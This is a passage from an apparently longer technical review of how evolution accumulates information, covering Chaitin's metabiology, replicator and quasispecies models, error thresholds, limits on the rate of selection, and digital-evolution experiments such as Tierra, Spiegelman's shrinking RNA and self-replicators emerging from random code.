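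One can estimate how much of a program's information reflects its environment by comparing the genomes in a population. Suppose a program has twelve instructions of about five bits each, and two of them are idle. After many generations, the ten working positions are the same in almost every survivor, because a change there stops the copying, while the idle positions vary freely. A typical survivor then holds about 60 bits of algorithmic information, but only the 50 bits in the working positions reflect what succeeds in that computer. If the environment changes so that one of the working instructions no longer matters, its five bits stop counting, even though the genome is the same.

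Physical complexity, the information a genome stores about its environment, can keep rising under selection, though copying alone would not raise it. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* describes populations of digital organisms that store more and more information about a fixed environment, and argues that selection forces this increase. A genome can't hold more information about its environment than the environment contains, so the limit is lower in a simple environment than in a rich one. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that physical complexity may include aspects of the environment that do not affect fitness, and proposes counting only the information that bears on how selection works in that environment.

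Learning is another way to take in information. Mahoney himself estimated that a human brain can learn about 10<sup>9</sup> bits although evolution built it from only 10<sup>7</sup> bits of genetic information. By his figures, about 99% of what an adult can know must come from outside the genome.

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the closed-system argument to language models that learn from their own output. It argues that such a model degenerates if the share of outside information in its training shrinks to nothing, because it is then trained only to match what it already produces. The paper predicts a different outcome if something outside the model anchors the training. AlphaZero had no outside information either, but the rules of chess determined who won each game. This contrast suggests that a closed system can improve if it contains a reliable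 test of success.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, tried to prove how fast random mutation can accumulate information, in a project he called metabiology. In Chaitin (2010), *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity*, the organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means a fitter organism. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. A mutation *n* bits long occurs with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so simpler changes are more likely. If the new organism is fitter, it replaces the old one.

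Chaitin measures progress with the Busy Beaver function. BB(*N*) is the largest number that any program of at most *N* bits can output, and it grows faster than any computable function. By definition, no program of *N* bits or fewer can output a number larger than BB(*N*), so unlimited improvement at producing large numbers requires unlimited algorithmic information, unlike improvement at chess or multiplication.

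Chaitin then compares how many mutations it takes to reach a fitness of about BB(*N*) in three ways. In exhaustive search, evolution waits for a single mutation that throws the organism away and writes the best program of *N* bits. In cumulative evolution, random mutations build on earlier successes. In directed design, Chaitin picks the mutations himself and applies them in the best order. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

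| *N* | Exhaustive search (2<sup>*N*</sup>) | Cumulative evolution (*N*<sup>2</sup>) | Directed design (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 400 | 20 |
| 100 | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 10,000 | 100 |

The proof uses a number called Ω, the probability that a program with randomly chosen bits will halt. Each organism contains an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low. The organism runs all possible programs side by side until the ones that have halted account for that much probability, then outputs the number that have halted. The closer the estimate is to Ω, the larger the output. If the estimate is too high, the organism never halts.

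The useful mutations raise the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose Ω is about 0.7 and the estimate starts at 0. Adding 1/2 gives 0.5, which works. Adding 1/4 gives 0.75, which is too high, so the mutation fails. Adding 1/8 gives 0.625 and adding 1/16 gives 0.6875, and both work. Each attempt settles one more binary digit of Ω, here 1, 0, 1 and 1, so a designer who tries them in this order needs about *N* attempts for *N* digits.

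Under random mutation, each of these changes has to occur by chance. Describing the *k*th change takes little more than the number *k*, so it occurs about once in every *k* attempts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Getting the first *N* changes in order therefore takes about 1 + 2 + … + *N* attempts, or roughly *N*<sup>2</sup>/2. Mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no lasting harm, because the organism keeps the estimate it has reached. Chaitin could not rule out that random evolution is as fast as directed design.

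The model depends on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. It uses the oracle both to find out whether a mutated organism will ever halt and to discard mutations that would themselves run forever. Chaitin considers the first use acceptable and the second questionable. Without the oracle, evolution could get stuck on a program that never stops, and nobody could tell whether that program was just slow. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) confirms that the course of evolution in such a model is not computable.

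The information also comes from the oracle. Chaitin notes that each oracle reply in the directed version yields only one bit of progress, because Ω is incompressible. Metabiology is therefore consistent with the bound on closed lineages. It shows how quickly random mutation can collect information that the environment already contains.

The step counts measure attempted mutations, not computing time. Each useful mutation has to run the current organism until it halts to find its output, and an organism that outputs a number close to BB(*N*) takes at least that many steps. Even with an oracle that answered instantly, no physical computer could get far. The mutations are also powerful, since they can analyse and rewrite the whole organism. When Chaitin had allowed only small random edits to a program's bits, he could prove nothing better than exponential time.

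Later work removes part of the problem by limiting how long programs may run, so one can check whether a program finishes in time by running it. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports a proof by Felipe Abrahão that such programs can be expected to reach *n* bits of time-bounded complexity after on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup>(log *n*)<sup>2</sup> mutations. However, the mutations are still arbitrary programs, unlike random copying errors in a real genome.

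*Turing Machines and Evolution* (2017) rejects metabiology as a model of natural selection because metabiology reduces evolution to genes and oversimplifies the biology. One simplification that matters especially for self-replicating programs is that Chaitin's model contains only one organism at a time, which never copies itself and doesn't compete for memory or processor time. A fitter program replaces its predecessor at once, so it can't be lost by chance before it spreads.

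## How do replicator models describe selection?

Unlike the single organism in Chaitin's model, a fitter program in a shared memory has to spread by copying itself while competing with other self-copying programs. Replicator models describe this competition using only how fast each type copies itself and, in some versions, how often the copies contain errors. Because the models ignore what a replicator is made of, the same equations apply to programs, molecules and genes.

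### From copying to the replicator equation

Suppose a full memory holds *M* programs of several types, and each program of type *i* makes an average of *f*<sub>*i*</sub> new copies per cycle, where a cycle is one round of instructions. This rate is the type's fitness. If there were free memory, each type would grow exponentially, and a type that doubled every *T* cycles would have a fitness of ln 2/*T*, about 0.69/*T*. Because the memory is full, each new copy overwrites a random program.

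If type *i* has a share *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of the population, it gains *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*M* programs per cycle. All types together make *φM* new copies, where *φ* is the average fitness. These overwrite *φM* programs, and a share *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of the losses falls on type *i*. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *M* gives the replicator equation:

d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *φ*), where *φ* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

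The left side is the rate at which the type's share changes. The share grows while the type's fitness is above average and shrinks while it is below. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) derives the equation without a memory limit, by following each type's share of a growing population. So with fixed copying rates, the shares change the same way whether the memory is still filling up or full.

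If one program doubles every 80 cycles and another every 100, then in 400 cycles the first can double five times and the second four times, so the ratio of the first to the second doubles every 400 cycles. If the first starts as one program in a thousand, the ratio has to double almost ten times to get from 1:999 to 1:1, which takes just under 4,000 cycles.

| Cycles | Share of the faster program | Average copies per program per 1,000 cycles |
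|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 2,000 | 3.1% | 6.99 |
| 4,000 | 50.6% | 7.81 |
| 6,000 | 97.0% | 8.61 |
| 8,000 | 99.9% | 8.66 |

When fitnesses are fixed, the population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. This is the simplest form of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The variance is about 250 times as large when the two programs are equally common as it is at the start, so most of the improvement comes in the middle of the process. Once only one type is left, the variance is zero and the average stops rising.

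The equation also ignores the risk that random deletion wipes out a new type early. If the faster type starts as a single program among 1,000 and copies finish at random moments, it dies out about four times in five.

### When growth is not exponential

The faster program wins because a program that copies itself without help from others makes the same number of copies per cycle whether its type is rare or common. For some replicators, the copying rate depends on how common their type is. The table gives three growth laws for the number *n* of replicators of one type, with the equations from *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017). *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) works out which types survive under each law.

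| Growth | Equation | Typical cause | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | d*n*/d*t* = *k*√*n* | copies stick to their originals | all types |
| Exponential | d*n*/d*t* = *kn* | each replicator copies itself alone | the fittest type |
| Hyperbolic | d*n*/d*t* = *kn*<sup>2</sup> | copying takes two replicators | usually the type that is already common |

*What it takes to solve the Origin(s) of Life* (2023) reports parabolic growth in early experiments with molecules that act as templates for their own copies. A new copy tends to stay attached to its template, and neither can act as a template until they separate. The more molecules of a type there are, the larger the fraction stuck in pairs, so a common type copies more slowly per molecule than a rare one. A rare type therefore always recovers. If one type has a copying constant *k* 25% larger than another's, and random removal keeps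 the total fixed, the faster type settles at about 61% of the total and the slower at about 39%.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the model, the population becomes infinite after a finite time, but a real population runs out of material first. A common type has the advantage because its members find partners more easily. A newcomer with a growth constant 25% larger wins only if it starts with more than 44% of the population. If it starts as one in a thousand, its growth constant must be over 999 times as large. Bratus and colleagues prove that average fitness still rises throughout, but it can end at the lower of two peaks. *The monetary growth order* (2012) mentions the genetic code as a possible result of such once-and-forever selection.

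A self-replicating program multiplies exponentially if it needs no partner and its copy is separate as soon as it is finished. Even then, survival of the fittest depends on what happens when space runs out. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) points out that all replicators also survive in the logistic equation, a standard model of limited resources. In that model, copying slows and finally stops as space fills up, and none die. The paper refers to the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith for examples of the three growth laws.

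Suppose the two programs from the example again start at a ratio of 1:999, in a memory with room for 100,000 programs, and nothing is deleted. The faster program's share rises from 0.1% to about 0.3% by the time the memory is full, then stays there. Limited memory therefore produces lasting selection only if something also removes old programs to make room for new copies.

### How long a genome can selection preserve?

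The replicator equation assumes perfect copies. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen published a model that adds errors, now known as the quasispecies model. In the version with separate generations, type *j* leaves *w*<sub>*j*</sub> offspring, and a fraction *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> of them come out as type *i*. The next generation's share of type *i* is

*x*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = (*q*<sub>*i*1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>*i*2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)/*w̄*,

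where *w̄* is the average number of offspring. Without errors, the type with the most offspring takes over completely. With errors, it keeps producing mutants, and the population settles into a stable cloud of related genomes, which Eigen named a quasispecies.

If errors are too frequent, the cloud falls apart. Suppose the best genome has *L* instructions and leaves *A* times as many offspring as any other genome, and each instruction is wrong in a copy with probability *μ*. A copy is exact with probability (1 − *μ*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If one ignores the rare mutants that turn back into the best genome, it persists only if *A*(1 − *μ*)<sup>*L*</sup> is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the maximum length:

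*L*<sub>max</sub> ≈ ln *A*/*μ*.

The error threshold is the mutation rate at which a genome of a given length reaches this limit. With a twofold advantage and an error rate of 0.005 per instruction, the maximum length is 0.693/0.005, or about 139 instructions. The table shows what happens to longer and shorter genomes at the same error rate. Its third column gives the number of exact copies per parent, relative to the number of offspring that any other genome leaves.

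| Length in instructions | Chance of an exact copy | Exact copies per parent | Final share of the best genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 1.56 | 56% |
| 100 | 61% | 1.21 | 21% |
| 130 | 52% | 1.04 | 4% |
| 139 | 50% | just under 1 | practically none |
| 200 | 37% | 0.73 | practically none |

When genomes are longer than 139 instructions, the best one still leaves twice as many offspring as its competitors, but too few are exact copies to sustain it. In the model, the population then spreads almost evenly over all possible sequences, so selection no longer preserves the best one. Average fitness can also fall in populations with shorter genomes. For example, a population that starts with only the best 100-instruction genome has an average fitness of 2, which falls to 1.21 as mutants accumulate.

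The maximum genome length depends much more on copying accuracy than on selective advantage. Halving the error rate doubles the maximum length, while raising the advantage from 2 to 1,000 increases it only about tenfold. For molecules that copy without proofreading, *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives error rates of 0.01 to 0.001 and maximum lengths of roughly 100 to 1,000. These limits create a paradox about the origin of life, because enzymes that correct copying errors presumably need longer genomes. The paradox doesn't arise for digital organisms when the experimenter sets their error rate.

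The model assumes that all mutants can still copy themselves, but many mutant programs can't. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) treats copying errors as deaths and derives the same formula, with the number of offspring in place of the advantage. With two offspring and an error rate of 0.01, the limit is between 69 and 70 positions. A longer genome leaves less than one exact copy per parent, so the population dies out instead of spreading over other sequences.

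The same arithmetic explains "survival of the flattest", the success of slow but robust programs at high mutation rates. Suppose one program leaves 2 offspring and breaks if any of its 100 instructions changes, while another leaves 1.5 offspring and breaks only if one of 30 particular instructions changes. At an error rate of 0.005 per instruction, the fast program leaves an average of 1.21 working offspring and the slow one 1.29, so the slow one wins. At an error rate of 0.001, the averages are 1.81 and 1.46, so the fast one wins.

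Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, warn that the formula holds only if one genome stands out and all others are equally inferior. With some other distributions of fitness, there is no sharp threshold. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats the threshold as an ordinary balance between mutation and selection, with a limit of about 1/(*μs*) positions if each error reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. At an error rate *μ* of 0.005, the limit would be about 20,000 instructions if each error reduced fitness by 1%. The amount of code that selection can preserve therefore depends on how much damage a typical error does.

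Some evidence suggests that evolving code grows until it reaches such a limit. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) evolved populations of 300 Turing machines for 50,000 generations and rewarded them for writing a prescribed pattern on a tape. New code started inactive, and mutations could switch it on. At each mutation rate, selection could maintain only a limited amount of active code, and the populations evolved towards that limit. The simulator copied the machines, so they were not self-replicators. But based on their mathematical models, Musso and Feverati attribute the result mainly to mutation and selection, not to any peculiarity of Turing machines.

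### How many bits can selection add in a generation?

A simple argument limits how fast selection can improve a genome by adding information to it. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children reproduce, selection has narrowed 16 possibilities to 2. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, counts this as three bits, because each bit halves the number of possibilities. If a population only doubles before half of it dies, the limit is one bit per generation.

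The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached the one-bit limit in 1961. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the number of deaths needed to establish a new version of a gene doesn't depend on how strongly selection favours it. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how Kimura equated this number with the information gained. When a type grows from one in a thousand to the whole population, the gain is about ten bits, since 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000. If the population doubled each generation and was then cut back to its original size by removing only other types, the type would take over in ten generations, at one bit each. The faster program in the example needs about 8,000 cycles, or 80 doublings of its competitor, so it gains only about an eighth of a bit per generation.

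Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit from 1995 of log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the number of offspring per pair. For 16 offspring, the limit is again three bits. Worden counts only information that shows up in an organism's traits. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue and half brown eyes to all blue. Worden expects real evolution to be slower than the limit. A new organ might require 40 bits and raise fitness by 20%, in ten steps that each add four bits and 2%. Worden estimates that each step would take about 130 generations to spread, so the average is 0.03 bits per generation. Waiting for the right mutations would slow it further.

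The physicist David MacKay challenged the 1995 limit in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the better half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, in which children mix the genomes of two parents, it gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

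Recombination keeps renewing the differences on which selection acts. Random genomes of 10,000 bits contain 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half is about 0.8 standard deviations above average, so one round of selection adds about 40 good bits. When the survivors mix their genomes, their children carry new combinations of good bits, so the next round can add nearly as many. Without mixing, children resemble their parents, and only new mutations can make them better.

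Worden objects that the number of good bits is not a proper measure of information, but changing the measure doesn't remove the disagreement. The objection has some merit, because after the first round, when 50.4% of the bits are good, the genome holds only about half a bit more information than a random one by the usual measure. But once three quarters of the bits are good, the next round adds about 35 good bits, which amount to about 55 bits of information by the same measure.

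Worden's other, stronger objection is that fitness is rarely a simple sum, because the parts of an eye or a chain of chemical reactions work only together. In a program, too, ten improvements elsewhere can't make up for a broken copying loop. Programs that copy themselves without a partner don't recombine in any case, so MacKay's slower rate applies to them.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general limit. They measure how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. Selection that reliably fixes one of 32 possible instructions at a position contributes five bits. They express the cost of selection in bits too:

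*C* = the sum of *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub> over all types,

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is a type's fitness divided by the average. If the better half of a population has all the offspring in equal numbers, *r* is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and *C* is one bit. The most that a population of *N* asexual individuals can gain per generation is *N* × *C*. With two selected parents per child, it is twice that. For 1,000 programs and a cost of one bit, the new limit is 1,000 bits, compared with one bit under the older rule.

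The older limits assumed strong selection, which is inefficient. A new mutation in one of *N* individuals has a 1/*N* probability of eventually taking over by chance alone. Selection can make it take over at once by letting only that individual reproduce, but this gains just one bit per unit of cost. Much of the selection goes into determining how the mutation spreads, and only the final outcome counts as information. Selection that only slightly improves the odds can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost, but it must act on many positions at once to gain much in total.

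Under this limit, selection could put up to 600 million bits into the human genome, a tenth of its capacity, in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

Populations also have to keep the information they gain, and recombination makes a large difference to how much they can keep. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins imagines a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding flies. She releases the flies, and her friend Bob catches one and reads the message from its genome. The length of the longest message she can send reliably equals the amount of information selection can maintain against mutation.

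If the better half of the population breeds and the genome is short enough to stay free of errors, selection can maintain at most ln 2/*μ* bits of information, where *μ* is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.005 this is 139 bits, which matches Eigen's limit for genomes with two possible values per position. Without recombination, even the strictest selection in a population of *N* can maintain only on the order of ln(*N*)/*μ* bits. With thorough recombination and a very long genome, the maximum is proportional to 1/*μ*<sup>2</sup> and is about 4,600 bits at the same error rate.

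Each position then holds very little information. In a genome of a million positions, only about 54% would match Alice's target. Hledík and colleagues simulated 1,000 positions in a population of 40 and found that selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per position. This works for a trait such as height, to which many genes each contribute a little. A program with nearly half its instructions wrong would not run, unless its code were redundant enough for the errors to cancel out.

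### When fitness depends on the other types

With fixed fitnesses and exact copying, average fitness never falls. But a program's copying rate often depends on what else is in the memory. Suppose helpers produce something other programs can use, while freeloaders use it without contributing. A freeloader makes 5 copies per 1,000 cycles, plus up to 4 more in proportion to the share of helpers. A helper gets the same benefit but makes one copy fewer because of the work of helping.

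In a population of helpers, each program makes 8 copies per 1,000 cycles. A new freeloader makes 9, so it spreads. When half the population are freeloaders, each freeloader makes 7 copies and each helper makes 6, for an average of 6.5. Freeloaders always make one more copy than helpers, so they eventually take over, and then each program makes only 5. Selection favoured the faster copier at every step, yet the average fell from 8 to 5. If the helpers' product was a useful computation, the population can no longer perform it.

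A different version of Fisher's theorem covers this case. Baez (2017), in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, proves that the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness, where learning means a change in the mix of types. The population of helpers learns in this sense as the freeloaders take over, even though its average fitness keeps falling.

Replicators that help each other copy can also form a stable system. To get around the error threshold, Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring in which each type helps the next one copy itself. Several short genomes, each below the maximum length, could together hold more information than a single genome within that limit. Bratus and colleagues prove that no member of a simple hypercycle dies out. The members' shares of the population settle down in hypercycles of up to four members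 and keep oscillating in larger ones. Two hypercycles can't coexist for long, and which one survives depends on their initial shares.

But a parasite can destroy a hypercycle. Suppose types 1, 2 and 3 form a ring, and a fourth type receives help from type 2 without helping any other type. If type 4 benefits more from this help than type 3 does, type 3 dies out. Type 1 then loses its helper, and the ring collapses.

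Less extreme newcomers can do damage too. If a new type competes with type 3 for the same help, the one that benefits more wins, regardless of how much it helps type 1. Such a replacement can lower average fitness under Bratus and colleagues' own equations, although they say it can only raise it. If all three rates of help are 1, the ring settles at an average fitness of 0.33. A newcomer that receives help at a rate of 1.1 but gives it at only 0.5 replaces type 3 and lowers the average to 0.26.

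None of these equations can generate a new ability. In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so selection can only change the shares of types present at the start. The quasispecies model does allow new types, because mutation gives every possible genome some share of the population. But if a genome has 100 instructions, each of 32 possible kinds, there are about 10<sup>150</sup> possible genomes, far more than any real population could contain. The modeller also has to specify the fitness of each genome in advance, whereas a real program's fitness follows from what its code does in a particular environment. The equations also represent only fitness, so they can't show whether a program has become more capable.

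## What evolves when only copying is rewarded?

In Tierra, Ray's simulated computer, nobody sets the fitness of each program in advance, so unexpected ways of copying can appear. But the environment rewards only copying. Programs became much better at copying, and some evolved elaborate ways of exploiting one another. None of the changes Ray describes gave a program an ability unrelated to copying.

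### How Tierra works

Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. Ray suspected that the number of different instructions was part of the problem. An ordinary instruction can contain a number, such as the address to jump to, and each number makes a different instruction, so a processor can have billions. Tierra has only 32 instructions, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. These instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to build any number it needs by flipping and shifting bits.

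Jumps therefore need another way to specify their destination, and Ray borrowed one from molecules, which find each other by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions serve only as marks, 0 and 1. A jump followed by the marks 0001 sends the processor to the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1110. The search usually extends 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, so it can end inside another program.

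The memory holds about 60,000 instructions. A program can write only to its own block of memory and to one it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere. The processor gives each program a short turn. If all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer turns to copy themselves. Ray could remove this advantage by making each turn proportional to the program's length.

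When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it makes errors, so old and faulty programs are usually deleted first. The system also flips a random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it executes, and a bit in a new copy for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

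Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are marks. It finds its beginning and end by their marks, subtracts their addresses to get its length, and reserves a block of that length. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and starts the copy as a separate program. After about 400,000 executed instructions, about 375 copies fill the memory and the reaper starts work.

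### Parasites and their hosts

Programs of only 45 instructions usually appear within a few million executed instructions. A single mutation can produce them. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. If the third digit of 1100 changes from 0 to 1, the program finds the end pattern at the start of its copying routine and copies only the 45 instructions before it.

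An offspring without a copying routine can't reproduce on its own, but its search for one may find a neighbouring program's routine, which then copies it. Ray called such programs parasites. They need less time per copy than their hosts, so they spread while hosts are common. When hosts become rare, most parasites have no routine within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, and the reaper deletes the parasites. The hosts then recover, and both populations rise and fall in cycles.

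Some 79-instruction programs resisted parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite among them, it reproduced for a while and then died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance. Other hosts evolved into hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites. When a parasite's processor runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it copies the hyper-parasite from then on and never returns to the parasite's code. This drove the parasites to extinction.

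The hyper-parasites' descendants included 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only if a similar program lay just before them in memory. Ray called them social. Cheaters 27 instructions long then occupied the memory between them and captured their processors.

| Program | Fitness | Complexity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | high while hosts are common | lower | can't copy itself alone |
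| Resistant host | high when parasites are common | about the same | withstands some parasites |
| Hyper-parasite | high when parasites are common | about the same | can take over a parasite's processor |
| Social program | high next to its own kind | shorter code that relies on neighbours | can't copy itself alone |

Resistance and the capture of processors are new abilities that nobody programmed, but they are useful only in the competition over copying. Two of the four types can no longer copy themselves on their own. In one long run, ten programs each reached at least 20% of the population, and nine of them were parasites (Ray, 1995, *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*).

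Parasites also help other programs survive. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 lengths, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite at the start, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own. But parasites tended to disappear in runs where the programs had become very compact, so the contest that produced the new abilities often ended.

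### Shorter programs and better loops

The shortest program that copied itself without help had 22 instructions and was almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long the runs continued. In 1995 Ray compared four versions of the instruction set, and programs shrank in all of them. On average, the shortest programs were 34% to 60% as long as their ancestor, depending on the version.

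Programs also improved by a method that requires extra code. In the fourth version, the ancestor's copying loop copies an instruction, lowers a counter, checks whether the counter has reached zero, and jumps back to the start. Repeating the first two steps two or three times before each check reduces the overhead of checking and jumping per instruction copied. This technique, called loop unrolling, evolved in four of the eight runs. The table shows some of the results, with the length multiplied by the cost per instruction in the last column.

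| Length in instructions | Instructions copied per pass | Steps per instruction copied | Steps per full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |

The 24-instruction program copies itself faster than the 23-instruction one because unrolling the copy loop saves more time than the extra code adds. The 43-instruction program uses the fewest steps per instruction copied, but it needs 50% more steps for a full copy than the 24-instruction program because it has more instructions to copy.

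The simpler explanation for the longer programs, which Ray considered, is that their lineages were stuck because small changes no longer helped, although a better program existed. Ray also suggested that the longer programs might not be inferior, since their loops were more efficient. But when every program gets the same processor time, success depends on how long a full copy takes.

Unrolling the loop made the programs more complex. In the original instruction set, it required three sets of five instructions, each in a workable order. The order differs between sets, so the unrolled loop did not arise from simply duplicating a finished piece of code. The only capability that improved was copying. Ray wrote that freely evolving digital organisms "do no 'useful' work" and that people would have to select for such work deliberately.

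### Does extra length help?

The programs may have gained no new abilities because competition kept them short. Ray tested this by giving programs processor time in proportion to their length. After a long period of little change, the populations abruptly shifted to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured whether such programs were also more complex. The measure estimates how much information, counted in instructions, a program's behaviour depends on. Behaviour here means the results of pairing the program with others from the same run. As with physical complexity, idle positions add nothing. During a run of six billion instructions, the maximum program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, while a 397-instruction descendant with mostly idle code scored about 34.

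An intermediate reward for length worked slightly better. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish made processor time proportional to length raised to a power between 0.9 and 1. At a power of 1, programs kept growing until one occupied more than half the memory and had no room for a copy. At 0.96, a program with nearly twice the ancestor's complexity appeared within the first 50 million steps. Another program more complex than the ancestor appeared after about four billion steps, and all later ones were simple. Standish called this a small pilot study and saw no evidence of open-ended growth. This suggests that allowing longer code isn't enough to sustain growth in complexity if the extra code isn't useful.

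### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

The same loss of unneeded code occurs in chemistry. More than 20 years before Tierra, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) ran a comparable experiment in test tubes, described in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and mixed it with chemical building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh mixture, and repeated this 74 times. Along the way they cut the wait to five minutes, so that the molecules that were copied fastest had the best chance of getting into the next sample.

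By the end, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The total amount of RNA grew 2.6 times as fast as with the original molecule, and because each molecule was shorter, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. But after the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious viruses. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes.

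The RNA's fitness rose while its complexity and capability fell. The RNA is only partly comparable to a self-replicating program because, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, an enzyme has to copy it. It is more like a Tierra parasite with an unlimited supply of hosts, since the researchers added fresh enzyme at every transfer.

Spiegelman's group got a different result in another experiment, in which they added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks the copying of RNA. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and was more resistant to the chemical. Selection kept this new ability because it helped the RNA get copied.

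### Self-replicators from random code

Tierra and the RNA experiment both began with something that could already be copied. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began instead with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In its main language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result, and separates the two halves.

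There is no fitness function, and the computer never adds or removes programs. A program can multiply only by writing its code over its partner's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues checked for such copying by compressing the memory, because many copies of the same program compress to a small size. Self-replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Without mutation, they took over in about half of the runs. When runs lasted only 128 epochs, they took over in three of 1,000.

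The team concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, not from lucky starting code or mutation. *BFF*, a later study by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) that shares two authors with the first, does not support this conclusion. The researchers note that compression can detect a self-replicator only after it has spread, so they developed a test that can detect the first one. The test runs a program next to random code five times in a row, repeats this in several separate trials, and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same.

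| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs modifying one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction finds self-replicators faster than sampling with equally likely bytes, but much more slowly than sampling with a better mix. The byte 64 helps because it can set the pointers exactly one program length apart. The comparison shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-replicators, but it doesn't show that blind mutation is always faster, because people chose the better mixes. Self-replicators do need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could combine pieces of copied code, self-replicators still appeared but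 no longer took over.

After the takeover, the programs mostly got better at copying. In one BFF run that the 2024 team traced in detail, the first self-replicator could not handle zeros, which end a loop in that language. Zeros disrupted the population for a time, and then a new family of self-replicators took over. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and programs that copied all 64 bytes soon built on this.

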